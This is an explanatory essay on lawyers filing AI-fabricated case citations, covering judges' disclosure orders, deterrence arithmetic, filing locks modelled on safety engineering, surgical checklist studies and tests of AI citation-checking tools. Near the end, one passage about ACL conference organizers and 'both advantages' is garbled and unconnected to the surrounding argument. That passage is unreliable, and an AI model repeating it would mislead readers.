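In Illinois, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes ordered parties to disclose which AI tool they used and how, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI*. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* records that he was discussing pulling the order back almost a year later. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues against such orders because some are vague and others cover tools that don't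 hallucinate. The orders may also expose a lawyer's private preparation. Because they differ from judge to judge, a lawyer can break one without knowing it exists.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) concludes that the patchwork of disclosure rules has done little to stop fake citations, and calls for a nationwide rule with a stronger deterrent. That conclusion could be true, but continued filings with fake citations don't establish it, because there might have been more without the rules.

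### Would a lawyer who weighed the risk check?

Deterrence theory assumes that people compare what they gain from breaking a rule with what they expect to lose. A punishment's effect depends on how likely it is, how severe it is, and how soon it comes. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, summarizes the evidence on crime in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which says that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This summary draws on an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, so it isn't independent of Nagin's *Deterrence*, which refines the point by saying that the likelihood of being caught deters people, not the severity of what follows.

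Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to read the cases cited in a brief and could bill $300 an hour for other work. Skipping the reading saves $900. The expected cost of skipping it is the chance of a sanction multiplied by the sanction's size.

| Chance of a sanction | Size of the sanction | Expected cost | More than $900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | $250 | No |
| 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
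| 5% | $110,000 | $5,500 | Yes |

By this arithmetic, *Couvrette* greatly changes the calculation only if a lawyer expects that penalty every time. If one sanction in 100 is $110,000 and the others are $5,000, the average is $6,050. At a 5% chance of being sanctioned, the expected cost is then about $300, still far below $900.

The arithmetic also treats likelihood and severity as interchangeable, since doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. The research on crime suggests that raising the chance of a fine from 5% to 20% would deter people more than quadrupling the fine. No one knows the real chance for lawyers, but 5% may well be too high. An unchecked 20-citation brief from the best GPT-4o release has about a 22% chance of containing a fabricated citation, so a 5% chance of a sanction would mean that courts catch and punish nearly a quarter of such faulty briefs.

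When courts award opponents fees for the hours they spend exposing fake citations, they encourage them to speak up, which could make getting caught more likely. That is a better argument for fee awards than their size. Punishment is also slow. Brigandi filed his first fake citations in January 2025, and Clarke didn't fine him until December.

But the calculation doesn't justify skipping the simplest check. Looking up 20 cases takes about two and a half minutes, or $13 of this lawyer's time. Even the $250 expected cost of a *Mata*-sized fine is about 20 times that, without counting the damage to the lawyer's reputation. A lawyer who weighed the risk would have been looking up every case since 2023. Those who still cite nonexistent cases must either think the chance of getting caught is tiny or, as is often more likely, not be weighing it at all.

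Even a fine of $110,000 does not directly deter a lawyer who sees no risk. Ramirez said he didn't know AI could invent cases. Others assumed a colleague had checked, or forgot to check in the rush to file. Research on crime is a poor guide to these lawyers' behavior because it mostly concerns people who choose to break the law.

Large penalties could still work indirectly by influencing law firm managers, who have time to weigh risks when a tired lawyer working late does not. In December 2025 an Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over fabrications in a brief for Chicago's housing authority. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that she hoped higher fines would make firms take notice, and that it might take a "ruinous" one. Higher fines wouldn't help much if courts keep excusing firms that have a written policy, and solo lawyers have no manager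 to respond to a fine.

### How to find out

Judges have raised penalties in response to the growing number of cases involving lawyers, so the rise in both doesn't show that penalties are useless. The number of cases has recently leveled off. The timing fits last winter's heavier penalties, but better AI tools could have produced the same pattern.

No published study appears to compare courts with and without a certification rule, so the effect of these rules is unknown. Comparing raw case counts would mislead. Judges may adopt a rule because they have seen many fakes, and a judge who cares enough to adopt one may also look harder for fakes and find more.

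Researchers could avoid the first problem by using federal courts, many of which assign new cases to judges at random. They could choose districts where only some judges require certification, then check every citation in a random sample of briefs filed with each group of judges, without knowing which judge had the case. Checking the briefs rather than just counting sanctions orders would deal with the second problem.

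The sample would have to be large. If 2% of briefs before judges without a rule contained a fabricated citation, and 1% of briefs before judges with one did, researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might also underestimate the effect, since a lawyer who gets used to checking citations for one judge may do it for all of them. Adding a nearby district where no judge has such a rule to the comparison would help show whether that happens.

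Oregon would be a good place to study the effect of fines. Its Court of Appeals announced its schedule of fines on December 3, 2025, in a case where the fine came to $2,000. Researchers could compare briefs filed there before and after that date with briefs filed in Washington state's appeals courts over the same months. Lawyers can't fully predict a fine from the schedule, though. In March 2026, the Oregon court applied it to a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, for a total of at least $16,500. The court then capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed the office's procedures.

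## Which changes to the work itself catch fabricated citations?

A law firm can make fabricated citations much harder to file by arranging the work so that no brief goes out until someone has opened every source. Safety engineers generally trust such changes more than training or written policies. But evidence from surgery suggests that even a good check does little if people record it as done without doing it. Software can already find most invented cases, though it misses many subtler errors and raises many false alarms.

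### Stronger and weaker safeguards

The patient-safety center of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (NCPS) ranks the remedies a hospital could adopt after an accident, largely by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. The legal examples in the table are not from NCPS.

| Rank | Medical examples | Equivalents for court filings |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Forcing functions, simpler processes, standard equipment | A system that blocks filing until someone has opened each source |
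| Intermediate | Checklists, software changes, lighter workloads | A citation checklist, software that flags suspicious citations |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | An AI course, an AI policy, a click box, a second lawyer's review |

Nearly all the safeguards that failed at the large firms belong in the bottom row, including Sullivan & Cromwell's training, written policy and separate citation review. Double checks rank this low because they work only if the second person remembers to do the review and does it properly. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Action Hierarchy Tool* gives the example of one person calculating a dose and another reviewing the calculation. Cranford and Lunsford each had a chance to check Butler Snow's motions, and neither opened a cited case.

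The ranking is partly a matter of judgment. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of similar rankings in healthcare, notes that these rankings order remedies by presumed effectiveness. The Joint Commission's *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* tell hospitals to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for each cause of an accident, but add that weaker remedies, such as training and policy, are often necessary too. Likewise, a lawyer who has to confirm that a case supports a point still needs to know how to read the case.

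A forcing function blocks the next step in a process until someone has done a required check. The University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* gives the example of Audi cars that lurched out of control in the 1980s when drivers shifted out of park. Drivers now have to press the brake pedal before shifting, which protects them whether or not they have heard of those accidents. A similar forcing function for briefs would work even if a lawyer had missed the news about *Mata*, or had read it but was in a hurry.

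Removing the hazard altogether would be better still. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of accident investigations in mental healthcare, puts this at the top of its version of the ranking. For a brief, that could mean using AI to draft the argument with blanks for the citations, then having the lawyer fill each blank from a case open on the screen.

### A lock on the filing step

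Suppose a firm lets only its filing clerk submit papers to a court. The process could work like this:

1. Software lists every citation in the finished draft, including those in footnotes.
2. The clerk retrieves each source from a legal database by typing in the citation, and links the list to that copy.
3. A named person who didn't write the draft reads the source, marks the passage the brief relies on, and compares the names, numbers and quotations.
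4. If anyone later changes a citation or the sentence it supports, that line of the list reopens.
5. The clerk files the brief only when every line is complete.

This would have stopped the *Mata* brief at the second step, because the citation for *Varghese* brings up *J.D. v. Azar*. It would also have stopped Butler Snow's motions, even though Cranford trusted his supervisor, because the clerk wouldn't have needed to doubt anyone to look up the cases. Judge Wingate's rule that his staff attach printed copies of every cited case works similarly.

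People could still get around it. When Castel ordered copies of the cases in *Mata*, the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written, so the copy has to come from the database, not from the drafter. A working link isn't enough, because the link for *Varghese* would open a different, real decision. A tired checker could also confirm 20 lines without reading anything. Requiring the checker to mark a passage makes that harder, and a partner could review a few marked copies each week to see whether the marks make sense.

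Emergencies are a bigger problem. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its motion the day after the case began, and any firm would want a way to override the lock on a day like that. If lawyers can override it freely, they will probably do so in the rushed cases where errors are most likely. A firm could require a senior partner's name on each override and finish the check the next morning. Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked its filings in less than two days, so this seems feasible.

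The usual objection on behalf of small firms is cost. At five minutes per case, reading the sources for a 20-citation brief takes an hour and 40 minutes, or $500 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Most of that isn't a new cost, because someone should have been reading the cases anyway. The extra expense is the record and the second person. A solo lawyer has no second person and controls the filing password, so the lock becomes a checklist the lawyer can ignore. To make solo lawyers do the check, someone else would have to control the lock, such as the court or the software vendor.

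### Two studies of surgical checklists

Hospitals have tested the effect of adding a required check to skilled work. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stopped to go through it aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. The items included confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges.

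The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The share who died in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results across the province before and after hospitals adopted them and found almost no improvement.

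| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the physician Lucian Leape's explanation that the checklist probably "was not actually used". Hospitals reported 98% compliance, but Leape argued that whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked. He thought the benefit comes from doing what the list calls for.

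The eight hospitals had much more help. Each had a local project leader, support from its administration, and a full-time data collector. The researchers sent a training video and visited every site, and each hospital introduced the checklist in at most four operating rooms. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%. Staff with that much support still missed at least one of these measures for more than four patients in ten, so 98% compliance across a whole province is hard to believe.

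Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports other explanations from Atul Gawande, one of the researchers on the eight-hospital study. He objected that the Ontario study may have included too few operations, that the cases weren't complex enough, and that three months was too soon to judge. The first objection is weak if the true effect is large. In the four hospitals from high-income countries, the fairest comparison, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%, though that change was not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the Ontario researchers would have needed about 16,500 operations in each period. That is about 125 for each of the province's 133 surgical hospitals, so they almost certainly had enough. Reliably detecting a fall as small as the one they observed would have taken nearly 300,000 operations in each period.

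The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have improved for other reasons, such as having a researcher present. Haynes and colleagues tracked complications through patients' charts and by talking to staff, while the Ontario study used administrative records, which may miss some.

Scotland's experience supports Leape's explanation. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* describes a program that ran for several years, with a local champion in every hospital and continuing checks on how staff used the list. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, summarizes a later study of millions of Scottish hospital admissions, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such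 trend. But the checklist was one part of a national safety program, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

According to AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a US government summary, Leape wanted governments to pay for local efforts instead of ordering hospitals to adopt a checklist. A law firm that adds "all citations verified" to its filing form is doing roughly what Ontario did with its surgical checklist. A marked copy of each case is better evidence of checking, because it is hard to produce without opening the case.

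### How well software finds the errors

Software could do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short passages. A thousand came from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of these passages. The other 300 were language models' descriptions of what real cases had decided, and most were wrong. The researchers kept 390 of the 1,300 passages for the final test.

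They then had GPT-5 work as an agent that could take up to 30 steps per passage to look up citations, open decisions, search their text and search the web. The decisions came from CourtListener, the free database.

Two measures describe how well such a checker does. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that turn out to be right. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, so it found more than four errors in five, but about six of every ten warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two:

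F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this comes to 55.0%. Without the ability to look anything up, its recall was only 58.2%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, in the company's own agent program, Claude Code.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 83.8% |
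| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Claude Code has the better F1 score even though it missed more than a third of the errors, because F1 weights false alarms and missed errors equally. A lawyer facing sanctions might prefer GPT-5's results. But a wrong page number rarely gets anyone into trouble, and such errors make up a good part of what Claude Code missed. Both models have successors, so the best checkers available today are probably better.

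The perfect scores for nonexistent citations look better than they are. Judging by the percentages, the test contained only about 31 such citations, and a checker that finds all 31 could still miss as many as 9% in the long run. The researchers also invented the series of law reports in these citations, which makes them easier to notice than *Varghese*, with its real series and plausible page. The mismatched names are a closer parallel to *Varghese*, and GPT-5 found all of those as well. For quotations, the test may be harder than real life, because it changed only one or two words in a real quotation, whereas chatbots often make up the whole sentence.

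False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in ordinary briefs than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were faulty. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and one is bad. At the test's rate of false alarms per sound citation, GPT-5 would produce about eight false warnings and Claude Code about one. After clearing seven false warnings, a lawyer may check the eighth less carefully.

Some false alarms happen because much American case law is behind a paywall. No free service has every court decision, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. The free copies often lack the official page numbers, which is a major reason the checkers did so badly on wrong pages. Of the decisions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

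The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code. The better models looked for other evidence, such as a later decision that cited the same case. A lawyer with Westlaw could clear up most of these warnings in seconds, but a tenant without a lawyer might have to drop a valid citation. Canada has much less of this problem because the nonprofit CanLII publishes court decisions from the whole country for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001.

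Real briefs are also much longer than the passages in the test, half of which had two citations or fewer. Even on these short passages, GPT-5 ran out of steps 29.5% of the time, often because it kept repeating searches that had already failed. Still, the checkers found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567.

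### Asking a second model

Another approach is to accept an answer only when two different kinds of model agree. Demir tested this in October 2026 by having two models choose a cited case's holding from a list that sometimes omitted the right one. One was an ordinary text generator, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other was a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option, including "none of these", instead of writing text.

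Gemini alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity gave the same one, the share fell to 9.4%. Adding the second model raised the cost by about 1%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions but adds 9.7 unnecessary lookups, so it is the better choice if a wrong citation is even 10% worse than an unnecessary lookup. For a court filing the difference is far larger, since a lookup takes minutes and a sanction can cost thousands of dollars.

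An error rate of 9.4% is still much too high to file the results unchecked. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In one of Demir's examples, all six text generators picked the same false holding. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times worse than an unnecessary lookup, the best arrangement for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but sent more than half the questions to a person.

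These figures come from a multiple-choice test in which Demir removed the right answer from almost a third of the questions, so they don't predict error rates in briefs. They still suggest that a cheap second model can help a lawyer decide which cases to read first.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because many firms can't send client material to an outside service. Demir trained a small model that a firm could run on its own computer, and it came within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy of the decision model it learned from. Training took about 90 minutes on a single workstation. But the small model still picked a wrong holding 31.2% of the time when the right one was missing.

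### Who could require a check

In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI, according to Henderson (2026), *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The Fifth Circuit had declined to adopt such a rule. The Tenth Circuit's rule is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Unless the clerk's office rejects filings that lack evidence of the review, the rule belongs with written policies at the bottom of the safety ranking, like the certification rules that some judges already had.

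A rule limited to filings that use AI also depends on people knowing and admitting that they used it. Checking every filing would be simpler, and the narrower rule may soon exclude few filings anyway. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

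Courts could build a citation check into their electronic filing systems. When someone uploads a brief, the system could look up each citation and, if it found no match, require a copy of the case before accepting the document. This would catch invented cases and mismatched names, though not misdescribed holdings. It would also cover filings by people without lawyers.

The system could block a citation to a real case minutes before a deadline. Asking for a copy of the case is fairer than rejecting the brief, but someone without a subscription may be unable to get one. The court could accept the brief provisionally and have a librarian look for the case the next day. Liu and colleagues worry that if courts keep raising sanctions without making citations easier to check, people without lawyers may give up on AI, even though they could benefit most from it.

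Hicks describes several free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, for checking AI's work against real court records. Because the tools are voluntary, they help only lawyers who remember to use them, a weakness that a forcing function is supposed to remove.

Companies that sell research software could block the export of a draft until the user has opened every case it cites, since their systems can record which cases a user has opened. Opening a case isn't the same as reading it, but this lock would have stopped Ayala, who never looked at the cases that Morgan & Morgan's tool had added to his motion. A company might fear that annoyed customers would switch to a product without the lock. Big law firms could reduce that risk by asking for the feature when they buy.

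Insurers could ask to see the completed citation lists for a few recent briefs instead of asking whether a firm has an AI policy. They could also offer a discount to firms that use a filing lock. Oregon's mandatory insurer could supply the software to every lawyer it covers, which would spare solo lawyers most of the expense.

ACL's conference organizers could refuse to publish a paper, and somebody other than its authors checked the references. Any of these checks would work best with both advantages.

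### Trusting the checker instead

Checking software can let more errors through if lawyers trust it as they once trusted the draft. Suppose a lawyer who reads every case catches 90% of misdescribed holdings, then starts using software that catches 66.4%, as Claude Code did in the Princeton test. If the lawyer keeps reading just as carefully, and the software's misses are unrelated to the lawyer's, only about 3% of the errors get past both. If the lawyer stops reading whenever the software reports no problems, about 34% get through, compared with 10% without the software.

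The California lawyer who relied on other AI tools to check his briefs made a similar mistake. One precaution is to have the person read the cases and record a judgment before seeing the software's report. This takes longer than checking only the flagged citations, so it would probably need to be part of the lock too.

Relying on software is much more reasonable for checking whether a case exists, because that takes only a database lookup, not a language model. If the lookup returns nothing, or a case with another name, someone has to find out why before the brief is filed. The lawyer can then spend the hour and 40 minutes checking whether the real cases say what the brief claims.
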